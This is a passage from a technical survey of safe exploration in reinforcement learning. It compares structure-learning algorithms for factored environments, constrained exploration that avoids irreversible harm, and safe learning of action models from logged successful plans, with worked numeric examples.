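In the earlier invented example with ten yes-or-no variables, action $a$ does harm exactly when $X_1=X_2=1$. A learner that knew this dependency, but not the probabilities, needed $m$ harmful trials. Now suppose the learner knows only that nothing has more than two parents.

Before SLF-Rmax can accept $\{X_1,X_2\}$ as the parents of the harm, it has to check that no other pair makes a difference. For example, the pair $\{X_3,X_4\}$ has four settings, and the learner needs $m$ observations of each alongside $X_1=X_2=1$. Each trial shows only one setting, so the learner needs at least $4m$ harmful trials. The other pairs among the remaining eight variables need the same number, but each trial counts toward every pair at once, so they need not raise the total.

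The learner also has to find the parents of the ten variables themselves, which again means comparing pairs with pairs. Four variables have 16 settings, so it needs at least $16m$ trials of $a$ in total. The agent can achieve both minimums if it can choose its states freely. In one list of 128 states, any four of the ten variables take each of their 16 settings exactly eight times, and 32 of the states have $X_1=X_2=1$. Trying $a$ once in each state on the list gives $m=8$.

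| Learner | Trials of $a$ | Harmful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $1{,}024m$ | $256m$ |
| Factored, structure given | $4m$ | $m$ |
| SLF-Rmax, $d=2$ | at least $16m$ | at least $4m$ |

So not knowing the structure multiplies the number of harmful trials by four here, which is still far fewer than the flat learner needs. This saving shrinks fast if the designer cautiously sets a higher bound. With $d=3$, each comparison covers six variables, and the harmful trials rise to $16m$. With $d=5$, each comparison covers all ten variables, and the learner needs $256m$ harmful trials, exactly as many as the flat learner.

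### "I don't know" and the meteorologists

Li, Littman and Walsh developed a theory of learners that can answer ⊥ in *Knows What It Knows* (2008), and called it KWIK after the paper's title. They designed it for settings where the learner's exploration affects which examples it sees.

In the version Diuk and colleagues use, the unknown is a function $h^*$ that gives the probability of some event for each input. The learner knows a class of functions to which $h^*$ belongs. In each round the environment picks an input in any way it likes, and the learner either predicts the probability or answers ⊥. After a ⊥ it observes whether the event happened. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run, two things must hold:

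- every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth;
- the total number of ⊥ answers stays below a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Many algorithms for combining expert advice always predict and try to make few mistakes in total. A KWIK learner may not make a wrong prediction, but it may decline to predict, by answering ⊥, as often as its bound allows. This is attractive for safety because the accuracy requirement covers any input, including a state that the agent has so far avoided. But the learner learns only by observing what happens after it answers ⊥, so the bound limits the number of trials whose outcomes it could not predict. The bound does not distinguish harmful trials from harmless ones.

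Diuk and colleagues pose structure learning as a problem about weather forecasters. A newcomer to a town with $k$ meteorologists wants to know whom to trust. Every morning each meteorologist announces a chance of rain, but the newcomer sees only whether it rains. Suppose the true chance is 0.7, one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.4. If each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the second forecaster's error. The best forecaster therefore has the lowest average score, even though the newcomer never observes the true probability.

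The adaptive $k$-meteorologists algorithm learns structure by treating each candidate set of parents as a "meteorologist" that must also learn its own probabilities.

1. For the current input, collect a prediction from every remaining candidate. If any of them is ⊥, answer ⊥ and use the outcome to train the candidates that could not predict.
2. If all predictions lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another, answer with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
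3. Otherwise answer ⊥ and observe the outcome. For each pair of candidates whose predictions differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$, add one to the pair's counter and add the difference in squared error to its running total.
4. When a pair's counter reaches a threshold of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$, discard the candidate with the larger error.

Whenever the predictions spread over more than $\varepsilon$, at least one of the two extremes differs from the correct candidate's prediction by more than $\varepsilon/2$. So every such round counts towards discarding some wrong candidate. There are at most $k-1$ of those, and the number of ⊥ answers grows with $k$, where SLF-Rmax has $k^2$:

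$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}\right)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\zeta_j\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{8},\frac{\delta}{k+1}\right).$$

Here $\zeta_j$ is the number of ⊥ answers that candidate $j$ needs to learn its own table. Diuk and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the first term by more than a constant factor.

Putting this procedure inside SLF-Rmax gives Met-Rmax. With $A$ actions, Met-Rmax acts near-optimally on all but on the order of $n^{d+3}Ad/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d=3$, doubling the number of variables $n$ multiplies this number of steps by 64.

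In the stock market test, Met-Rmax did about as well as factored Rmax even though it had to learn the structure. The other test was SysAdmin with eight machines in a two-way ring. A working machine with working neighbours failed with probability 0.05, and each failed neighbour added 0.3 to that probability. Factored Rmax learned fastest, followed by Met-Rmax and, a long way behind, SLF-Rmax. Diuk and colleagues chose each algorithm's $m$ in this test by trying several values in simulation. An agent in a real plant would have to repeat the harmful trials for each value.

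Discarding candidates by their errors can also reduce harmful trials. In the ten-variable example, suppose a careful experimenter fills the tables of all 45 candidate pairs evenly, which takes $4m$ trials of which $m$ are harmful. The candidate $\{X_3,X_4\}$ then predicts harm with probability 1/4 everywhere, and $\{X_1,X_3\}$ predicts it with probability 1/2 whenever $X_1=1$. Both are visibly wrong in states where $a$ does nothing bad, so the experimenter can refute them there. The same goes for every other wrong pair. The factor of four thus comes from SLF-Rmax's acceptance rule, and ignorance of the structure does not by itself impose it. (The two algorithms need not use the same $m$, and Met-Rmax, being optimistic, would not choose its trials so carefully.)

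The difference is larger in the eight-machine ring, if acting with four or more machines down counts as unsafe. A factored learner that knows the structure can learn every component from states with at most three machines down. SLF-Rmax with $d=3$ compares sets that together contain up to six machines, and 22 of the 64 settings of six machines have at least four down. Without unsafe trials, it returns ⊥ in every unsafe state. The meteorologists' tables involve only three machines each, so the agent can fill them and refute the wrong sets using safe states, then predict what happens in unsafe ones. These predictions depend on the bound $d=3$ being high enough. If it is too low, as with the shared power supply described earlier, they can be wrong without the agent returning ⊥.

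### LSE-Rmax, which needs no in-degree bound

SLF-Rmax and Met-Rmax both need $d$ as an input. Chakraborty and Stone's LSE-Rmax ("Learn Structure and Exploit with Rmax") does not. They start with an easier problem, in which the designer can order the variables so that the true parents come first. In a computer network, for example, the designer may know that a machine depends on its nearest neighbours without knowing how many of them it depends on.

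The learner keeps a model of every size $k$ from 0 to $n$, where the model of size $k$ looks at the first $k$ variables only. Let $\Delta_k$ be the largest difference between the predictions of the models of size $k$ and $k+1$, over all settings with enough data. The learner computes a threshold

$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2c_k}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2c_{k+1}}},$$

where $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$ are the numbers of observations behind the two predictions. If the extra variable is irrelevant, $\Delta_k$ stays below $\sigma_k$ with probability at least $1-\rho$. The learner picks the smallest $k$ for which this holds at $k$ *and at every larger size*.

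Without an order, the learner considers every subset of the variables and accepts one only if no way of extending it improves the predictions. This is much more expensive. If $d$ is the true in-degree, which the learner does not know, and each variable has $v$ values, the number of steps is of order

$$\binom{n}{2d}\,\frac{n^5d^2\,|A|\,v^{2d}\,T^3}{\varepsilon^7}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the planning horizon. With a known order, $v^{2d}$ becomes $v^d$ and the binomial coefficient disappears. The $2d$ arises because the learner may be using a wrong set of up to $d$ variables and has to compare it with the $d$ true parents. In the ten-variable example this again means four variables at a time, so the multiplier of four on harmful trials returns.

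The agent acts in phases of at most $T$ steps, most of which are ordinary Rmax phases. At regular intervals it runs an exploratory phase. It draws a number $k$ at random and gives the full fictitious bonus to every setting of $k$ variables in which it has not yet tried an action often enough. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, one phase in seven is exploratory. The return in the theorem is an average that includes the loss from these phases, and Chakraborty and Stone note that the return in an exploratory phase may be arbitrary.

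These phases matter because LSE-Rmax uses small models until the data contradict them. Suppose the agent in the ten-variable example has tried $a$ many times but never with $X_1=X_2=1$. It has seen no harm, so the smallest adequate model of harm has no parents and predicts none. SLF-Rmax and Met-Rmax would return ⊥ at $X_1=X_2=1$. LSE-Rmax predicts that $a$ is harmless there and treats the prediction as reliable. The agent discovers the error only if it tries $a$ there, either in an exploratory phase or by chance.

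Chakraborty and Stone left the exploratory phases out of their experiments because ordinary phases were enough to find the structure. They ran each test 50 times. In the stock market, LSE-Rmax had the right parents for almost 85% of the variables within 1,000 steps, followed the optimal policy from then on in every run, and earned as much as factored Rmax. In SysAdmin with eight machines, it found the parents in about 400 steps. It clearly beat Met-Rmax in both domains. For SysAdmin, though, it used the known order of neighbours and the assumption that all machines have the same structure.

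The experiments also set $\rho=0.99$, while the theory takes $\rho$ to be very small. When each prediction is based on 20 observations, the learner accepts an extra variable if the predictions differ by more than about 0.27 with $\rho=0.99$, compared with 0.73 with $\rho=0.01$. So the results are good evidence that the approach works on these two problems, but the theorem does not cover the version tested.

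### Eliminating parent sets while limiting regret

Osband and Van Roy had left open whether an agent could learn the structure and still keep its regret low. Rosenberg and Mansour's SLF-UCRL was the first algorithm to do both. It uses SLF-Rmax's comparison to eliminate candidates. For each variable, the agent keeps a list of candidate sets and removes $Z$ as soon as adding some $Z'$ changes the estimate by more than twice the margin of error in at least one setting. Because any one setting is enough, here too the agent can refute a wrong set in harmless states.

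The margin for a setting seen $N$ times, with estimated probability $\hat P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18\hat P\tau}{N}}+\frac{18\tau}{N},$$

where $\tau$ is a logarithmic term. With ten yes-or-no variables, sets of three (counting the action as a variable), 95% confidence and a million steps, $\tau$ is about 23.7. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the agent cannot strike out any candidate until it has seen some combined setting more than 850 times.

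In the meantime, many structures remain possible. With 45 candidate parent sets for each of ten variables, there are $45^{10}$, or about $3\times10^{16}$, combinations, too many to solve a planning problem for each. Rosenberg and Mansour instead let the policy choose the parent sets as part of the action. In the imagined environment, an action consists of a real action, a parent set for every variable, and a state that receives all the probability that the data leave uncertain. One call to a planner then finds the most favourable combination. Because the policy can make any variable depend on any other, this environment is no longer factored. So they split each time step into $2+\log n$ smaller steps that move the chosen variables into fixed places, which leaves no variable with more than $d+3$ parents.

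If $n$ is the number of variables including the action, $n_S$ the number of state variables, $D$ the diameter, $v$ the number of values and $L$ the number of settings of $d$ variables, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\binom{n}{d}\,n_S\,D\sqrt{vL^2T},$$

again leaving out logarithmic factors. Compared with an earlier bound for known structure, this is worse by $\binom{n}{d}\sqrt L$. In the case just described ($n=11$, $d=3$, $L=8$) that factor is about 467. Because regret grows with $\sqrt T$, an agent would need some 218,000 times as many steps for the same guarantee on its average loss. It may not really be that bad. Nobody knows whether the factor $\binom{n}{d}$ is necessary, and Rosenberg and Mansour think the meteorologists' method could remove $\sqrt L$, although it is unclear how to build it into an algorithm of this kind. They also prove that even with known structure,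 regret must grow exponentially with the number of parents.

The main experiment uses SysAdmin with four servers in a ring. SLF-UCRL eliminated the wrong parent sets, and its regret was similar to that of UCRL-Factored, which was given the structure, and much lower than that of a flat learner. However, with four servers, any two different sets of three together contain the whole network, so this test provides little evidence about large systems. If the designer knows some of the parents, the agent can start with shorter lists, and the bound improves accordingly.

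### How the assumptions can fail

**The next values are independent given the present.** All four algorithms look for arrows from the present to the next step, one target variable at a time. Suppose that at each step, with probability 0.05, a power cut takes down two machines together. Each machine's failure rate is then 0.05, and the learner estimates both rates correctly. But it multiplies them and predicts that both machines fail together with probability 0.0025, which is too low by a factor of 20. This error is dangerous if losing one machine is tolerable but losing both is a disaster. A better search for parents does not help, because the power cut happens within the step and no present variable records it.

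**The algorithms above assume that the in-degree bound $d$ is correct.** Suppose $a$ does harm exactly when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ (exclusive or), and all settings are equally frequent. Then half the trials are harmful whether $X_1$ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for $X_2$. Neither variable alone helps predict harm, so a learner that adds parents one at a time finds no improvement and stops. With $d=2$, the algorithms above avoid this mistake because they test pairs.

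With $d=1$, SLF-Rmax and Met-Rmax both wrongly predict 1/2. SLF-Rmax rejects $\{X_1\}$ because adding $X_2$ changes the predicted probability from 1/2 to 0 or 1, and it rejects $\{X_2\}$ because adding $X_1$ does the same. It accepts $\{X_3\}$, even though $X_3$ is irrelevant, because adding any single other variable leaves the prediction at 1/2. Met-Rmax makes the same error because all ten candidates predict 1/2. LSE-Rmax can recover because it also looks at larger models, and it rejects $\{X_3\}$ once it has enough data on $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ together.

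Setting the bound too low can leave the learner confident in wrong conclusions, and setting it too high leads to more harmful trials. Diuk and colleagues describe a known bound as a common assumption in structure learning, and leave open how to find the structure efficiently under weaker assumptions.

**The agent sees every relevant setting.** This depends partly on the agent, since an optimistic learner seeks out settings it hasn't seen, but some combinations may never occur. Suppose $X_3$ is a warning light that is on exactly when $X_1=1$, and harm again requires $X_1=X_2=1$. The sets $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_3,X_2\}$ then fit the data equally well. Now suppose the bulb fails, so $X_1=X_2=1$ but the light is off. Met-Rmax still has both candidates, which now disagree, so it correctly returns ⊥. SLF-Rmax also returns ⊥, because it has never seen the combination. But Rmax gives ⊥ the highest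 possible value, so the agent takes the action. SLF-UCRL has no ⊥ output, and its policy can use whichever remaining set predicts more reward.

An agent that refuses to enter dangerous states deliberately creates the same kind of gaps. A baseline policy that has kept a system safe for years also creates them, and a learner working from that policy's logs cannot fill them.

**LSE-Rmax's theorem assumes that every policy can reach every state.** This property, called ergodicity, rules out irreversible harm from the start. The requirement is so strong that, taken literally, even the original version of the SysAdmin benchmark violates it, because an administrator who reboots machine 1 at every step never sees it down again. SLF-UCRL needs only that *some* policy leads from any state to any other. A rover in a crater with no way out violates both conditions.

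**Missing a parent lowers the return.** Instead of the in-degree bound $d$, LSE-Rmax needs a planning horizon $T$ that meets Chakraborty and Stone's Condition 1. If the agent plans $T$ steps ahead with a model that lacks a true parent of any variable, its expected return must be more than $3\varepsilon$ below the optimum from every starting state. A return close to the optimum therefore means the model contains all the parents. Chakraborty and Stone argue that guessing a generous $T$ is safer than guessing a generous $d$, because the number of samples needed grows polynomially with $T$ but exponentially with $d$. They expect good results even when $T$ is only long enough to reveal most of the crucial parents.

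The condition is awkward for safety because the dependencies it can miss are those that hardly affect the reward. If the reward function leaves out the harm that $a$ does, an agent planning with a model that omits $X_1$ and $X_2$ as parents of that harm collects as much reward as one planning with the true model. The same happens if the penalty is small, or if it arrives after 50 steps and the agent plans only 20 steps ahead, as it did in the experiments. In all these cases the agent can collect a near-optimal return, and the theorem does not guarantee that its model of the harm is right.

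### Where the variables come from

All four algorithms also take the list of variables as given. Innes, Lascarides, Albrecht and colleagues (2018) call it unrealistic in many scenarios to assume that an agent knows the possible states, the actions and their causal structure in advance and that these never change. They present an agent that discovers possibilities it was unaware of when it began to learn. Vigorito and Barto (2009) relaxed a different restriction with an algorithm that learns factored models online when states and actions are continuous, but someone still has to specify the variables.

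Diuk and colleagues let a robot choose among its sensors. Their algorithm, SCRAM-Rmax, uses each sensor, or small set of sensors, to divide the floor into types of terrain, and keeps the one whose types best predict how the robot moves. They tested it on a LEGO robot with four artificial sensors, one of which matched the terrain. Over ten episodes, SCRAM-Rmax came second only to a learner that had been given the right sensor. A learner that used all four sensors eventually found the optimal policy, but by then its total reward had dropped below −28. A learner that had been given a wrong sensor never reached the goal. This is progress toward learning which variables matter, but it assumes that the right sensor or set of sensors is among the candidates.

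Putting every possible set of parents on the list can make it too long to search. Rosenberg and Mansour mention images as a factored system in which each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels where each pixel has nine parents (itself and the eight around it), there are about $3\times10^{30}$ candidate sets per pixel. A learner could not search them without being told which pixels are neighbours, which is most of the structure.

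A learned world model goes further and constructs its own variables from raw observations such as camera images. In a causal world model, the arrows between those variables are also supposed to remain correct when the agent intervenes. None of the four theorems covers the construction of variables, and a poor choice can remove the sparsity that the bounds rely on. Take the ring of ten variables, where each depends on itself and the one before it. Suppose the agent learns to describe the same states by ten other variables, $U_i$, each recording whether an odd number of $X_1,\dots,X_i$ equal 1. No information is lost, since $X_i=1$ exactly when $U_{i-1}$ and $U_i$ differ. But the next value of $U_{10}$ depends on all ten present variables, so the in-degree rises from two to ten, and the next values of $U_9$ and $U_{10}$ are in general no longer independent of each other. To benefit from any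 of these bounds, an agent that learns its variables must find ones with sparse dependencies. It must also keep any variable, such as $X_2$, that matters only in the rare states where somebody gets hurt.

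## Exploring without irreversible harm, before variables were used (2012–2019)

The structure learners' theorems, like most other guarantees for exploration, assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel objected that most physical systems would break before the agent had usefully explored them. A robot helicopter, for instance, cannot take off again after a crash. They constrained exploration to preserve the agent's ability to return, and two later groups built algorithms that start from a few safe states and enlarge the set step by step. None of these methods uses variables with separate parents, so each needs some other way to judge an action the agent has never tried.

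### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if, from any state, some policy reaches any other. Preserving this with certainty would rule out almost everything, since a very unlucky sequence of events can break most machines. Hence the safety level $\delta$ described earlier. In symbols, an exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

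$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \text{ by } \pi_r \text{ after following } \pi_o \text{ until time } T\big)\Big]\ge\delta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief (a probability distribution over transition models), $s_0$ is the home state, and $T$ is the random time of recall.

Averaging the possible models before checking whether an agent can return can overestimate its chance of returning. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The agent's chance of getting home is 1/2. In the averaged model, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 regardless of earlier failures, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's counter-examples shows the same problem.

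Checking the correct condition is NP-hard, so it is thought to have no efficient algorithm. The proof encodes a logical formula as the agent's road home. The formula is a list of clauses such as "$U_1$ or not $U_2$ or $U_3$". For each clause, the road has three parallel gates, one per term, and each gate opens only if its term is true. If the agent considers all truth values equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is hard because one variable can control gates in several clauses, so whether they open is correlated. The designer can't just assume such correlations away, because an agent needs them to learn about a gate before reaching it.

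Moldovan and Abbeel's tractable version uses the averaged model $\bar P$ after all, but charges a penalty for every uncertain step:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the chance of return calculated this way is never higher than the true one. For a gate that is open with probability 0.8, the penalty is $-2\times0.8\times0.2=-0.32$. The calculated chance $v$ then satisfies $v=-0.32+0.8+0.2v$, which gives 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, and the averaged model without the penalty gives 1. The method therefore estimates the probability of failure as 0.4, twice the true value, and they observed the same doubling in one of their grid worlds.

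The agent plans in two steps, and does so again after every move:

1. Find the return policy with the highest penalized chance of reaching home. This is an ordinary planning problem, and its solution gives a lower bound $v(s)$ on the chance of return from each state.
2. Find the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, provided that the expected value of $v$ at the moment of recall, less the penalties on the way out, is at least $\delta$. Linear programming can solve this constrained problem.

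The exploration bonus can come from Rmax or most other optimistic methods. The agent still heads for what it knows least about, but only if the probability that it can return is high enough.

In the grid-world experiments, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level, and it could see the heights of the surrounding squares. An explorer adapted from Rmax got stuck in low ground, while the constrained version uncovered more of the randomly generated maps. The Martian test used terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps.

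| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Requiring a safety level of 0.98 in the averaged model without penalties worked as badly as having no constraint. The safety level also applies to each plan separately, not to the whole expedition. If every move carried the full 2% risk allowed and the risks were independent, the chance of always having a way back would fall below one half after 35 moves.

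### Growing a safe set

Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause introduced the SafeMDP algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The agent knows which state each action leads to, and no action has a random outcome. It doesn't know the safety value $g(s)$ of each state, but it can measure this value with some noise, and it must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold $h$. This constraint also rules out reversible harm, and it applies at every step, whereas a ceiling on expected cost allows the cost to exceed it occasionally.

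SafeMDP models $g$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar states tend to have similar values. After a few measurements, the process gives every state, visited or not, a confidence interval from $l(s)$ to $u(s)$. Turchetta and colleagues also assume that $g$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$. The agent starts with a set of states that the designer knows to be safe and mutually reachable, and then repeats four steps:

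1. Mark a state $s$ as acceptable if some $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies $l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$.
2. Add an acceptable state to the safe set if the agent can enter it in one step from the current set and get back through acceptable states.
3. Among the safe states where a measurement might enlarge the set, go to the one with the widest confidence interval, by the shortest safe path.
4. Take a measurement there and update the intervals, stopping when all the relevant ones are narrow enough.

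For example, if $h=0$, $l(s')=1$ and $L=0.4$ per metre, the agent can accept states up to 2.5 metres from $s'$. Doubling $L$ reduces this distance to 1.25 metres.

If the assumptions hold, the agent never enters a state below the threshold during the whole run, except with a small probability chosen in advance. After finitely many measurements, it has also found every state that it could safely reach at the chosen accuracy. It does not explore safe states that it can reach only by passing through unsafe ones. The bound on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of safely reachable states, and that number can double with each added binary variable.

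Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. In 525 iterations it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that checked slopes without checking for a way back soon got stuck. Another version, which ignored slopes and assumed it could return from every state, crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. However, the experimenters used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and good coverage, and a rover on unfamiliar ground would need the right settings before it set off.

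The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which needs only a known $L$. On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 cells, exploration took 0.79 seconds and never broke the safety condition, while a successor of SafeMDP took 10.73 seconds and broke it once. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states against the successor's 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the size of that advantage is unclear. The method needs more measurements than a Gaussian process.

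### When the agent does not know where actions lead

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) dropped the assumption that transitions are known. It defines a state as safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to the initial safe set, rather than by a measured safety value. The method therefore prevents only irreversible harm.

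The agent relies on two constants. Taking the same action in two states a distance $d$ apart leads to outcomes at most $L_s d$ apart, and taking two actions that differ by $d$ in the same state leads to outcomes at most $L_a d$ apart. If the agent knows that $a'$ in $s'$ leads to $s''$, then $a$ in $s$ must lead to somewhere within

$$L_s\,d(s,s')+L_a\,d(a,a')$$

of $s''$. Each known transition gives such a region, and the true outcome lies where they all overlap. An action is safe if the whole overlap lies in the safe set, and a state joins the safe set if it has a safe action.

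In one of their two tests, a robot jumps along a line. It moves freely within 3 units of the origin. Beyond that is mud, where its jumps get weaker with distance until, from 9 units out, it can't move at all. Suppose the robot knows that a jump of $-3$ from position 3 lands on 0. Since $L_s=3$, the same jump from position 4 must land within 3 units of 0, which is all safe, so position 4 is safe too, although the robot has never been there. (The jump actually lands on 1.5.) If the robot also knows the mirror-image jump, it can repeat this argument with the enlarged safe set and extend the set almost to 4.5 on both sides. To extend it further, the robot has to try a jump whose result it doesn't yet know.

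The guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, if the constants are not set too low. Setting them too high only slows the agent down. In the mud test, random exploration got stuck after a few actions, while Bıyık and colleagues' method enlarged the safe set faster than the other cautious methods. In the second test, on hilly ground, no method found the whole safe set within 600 actions.

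Unlike Bıyık and colleagues' method, the algorithm in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) can handle random outcomes, because it accepts only states from which the agent can return despite chance. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between finding the largest zone that is safe under an uncertain model and using data from that zone to make the model less uncertain. It stops when the zone can't grow and the model can't improve. In classic control tasks, this agent never broke a constraint.

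### Similar states or shared components

An agent can't learn safely about an untried action unless some assumption links that action to what the agent has already observed. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

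SafeMDP and Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm both generalize to untried states or actions by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar states or actions have similar results. A factored learner instead relies on components that states share, which apply even when the rest of the state is very different. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition allows any correlated belief, so it is compatible with either assumption.

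Smoothness is more plausible for quantities such as slope, speed or temperature. A factored learner treats 59 and 60 degrees as separate settings, so no number of safe trials at 59 provides information about 60.

With yes-or-no variables, SafeMDP may be unable to generalize safely at all. In the earlier invented example with ten of them, action $a$ does harm exactly when $X_1=X_2=1$. Let the safety value of $a$ be 1 where it is harmless and 0 where it does harm, with a threshold of 0.5, and measure distance by the number of variables that differ. Some harmless states are one variable away from a harmful one, so $L$ must be at least 1. From a harmless state, SafeMDP can then guarantee a safety value of only $1-1=0$ for the nearest neighbours, which is below the threshold, so it can never certify $a$ outside its initial set. Lowering $L$ to 0.5 would make it certify harmful states too. A factored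 learner that knows $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the parents of the harm can apply what it learns in one state with $X_1=X_2=0$ to all 256 such states.

Learners that rely on smoothness also need many more trials when there are many variables. Kakade, Kearns and Langford showed in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (2003) that the number of trials such a learner needs depends on how many neighbourhoods it takes to cover the state-action space, not on the number of states. For ten variables, each on a scale from 0 to 1, there would be $10^{10}$ neighbourhoods of width 0.1 for each action. If each variable had only two parents, a factored learner using the same ten intervals per variable would have $10\times10^2=1{,}000$ components per action. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of their safe set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and both of their tests had one dimension.

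Plaut and colleagues study the same problem when the agent can ask a mentor for help. With $n$ dimensions, their bound on the number of requests over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests with one dimension and 530,000 with ten.

Smoothness, like sparse dependencies, can be lost if the designer describes the state badly. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm for a spot on an X-ray, a designer who described spots by size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as similar. A problem can also have both smoothness and shared components. For example, a machine's failure rate could depend on only two temperatures and vary smoothly with both.

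### If every mistake is reversible

Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, an agent that is certain its environment is ergodic can regard every policy as safe at every safety level. Chakraborty and Stone's theorem for LSE-Rmax assumes an even stronger form of ergodicity, so it applies only where the return constraint rules out no policies.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how dangerous unrestricted exploration can be without such an assumption. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

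Confining the learner to a returnable set could reconcile structure learning with a return constraint. Rosenberg and Mansour need only that some policy connects any two states, and this holds within SafeMDP's safe set, where a safe path leads from any state to any other. But SafeMDP finds this set using known transitions, and Bıyık and colleagues' agent finds its own using a known limit on how quickly transitions can change. A structure learner starts with neither, so it would have to identify which actions it can undo before learning what their effects depend on.

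## Ruling out unsafe actions without trying them (from 2017)

An agent that does not experiment avoids this problem. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) proposed an agent that learns from records of someone else's successful plans and takes an action only where the records prove it will work. Zhang and colleagues have the agent ask its user which variables it may change. Both approaches use variables to generalize. Without them, the first agent could only repeat recorded actions in recorded states, and the second would have to ask about one state at a time.

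### What the successes have in common

Stern and Juba start with environments in which nothing happens by chance. Each action has preconditions, the values that certain variables must have for the action to work, and effects, the values it then gives to certain variables. All other variables stay the same. The learner knows the variables but not the preconditions or effects. It receives logged runs, each a sequence of states and successful actions, and must produce plans that cannot fail. They have in mind cases like a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient and probably could not make a new plan if the first one failed.

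Write a state as the set of its variables' values. If the logs show action $a$ leading from states $s$ to states $s'$, then

$$\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq\bigcap_{(s,a,s')}s\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigcup_{(s,a,s')}(s'\setminus s)\subseteq\mathrm{eff}(a).$$

The first statement holds because a value cannot be a precondition if $a$ ever worked without it. The second holds because only the action can have produced a new value. The learner allows an action only where every condition in the intersection holds, meaning every condition that held in all the action's logged successes. It predicts only the effects in the union.

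In an invented example, a workshop has three variables: the saw's guard is up or down, the workpiece is whole or cut, and a warning lamp is on or off. The saw works whenever the guard is down, and running it cuts the workpiece and turns the lamp on. The learner sees three successes.

| Before | After | Conditions now required | Effects now predicted | States allowed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down, whole, on | down, cut, on | down, whole, on | cut | 1 |
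| down, whole, off | down, cut, on | down, whole | cut, lamp on | 2 |
| down, cut, on | down, cut, on | down | cut, lamp on | 4 |

The learner now has the true model. It has never allowed sawing with the guard up, and nobody had to try that to rule it out. After two successes, it still ruled out running the saw on a piece that was already cut, although this would have been harmless. If the workers had always switched the lamp on first, the learner would always require the lamp to be on.

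If the assumptions hold, the learner's only possible mistake is to rule out an action that would have worked. Its list of conditions always includes the true preconditions, so it never allows an action that would fail. It may not have learned all of an action's effects, as with the lamp after the first success. But it can miss an effect only if the variable already had the resulting value before every logged success, and in that case the value is also on the list of conditions. The learner therefore saws only when the lamp is already on, so the missing effect makes no difference.

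Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, proved that this model allows as much as any model can while being certain to be safe, given the same logs. A learner that allows more has to assume without proof that some actions are safe, as optimistic learners such as factored Rmax do by design.

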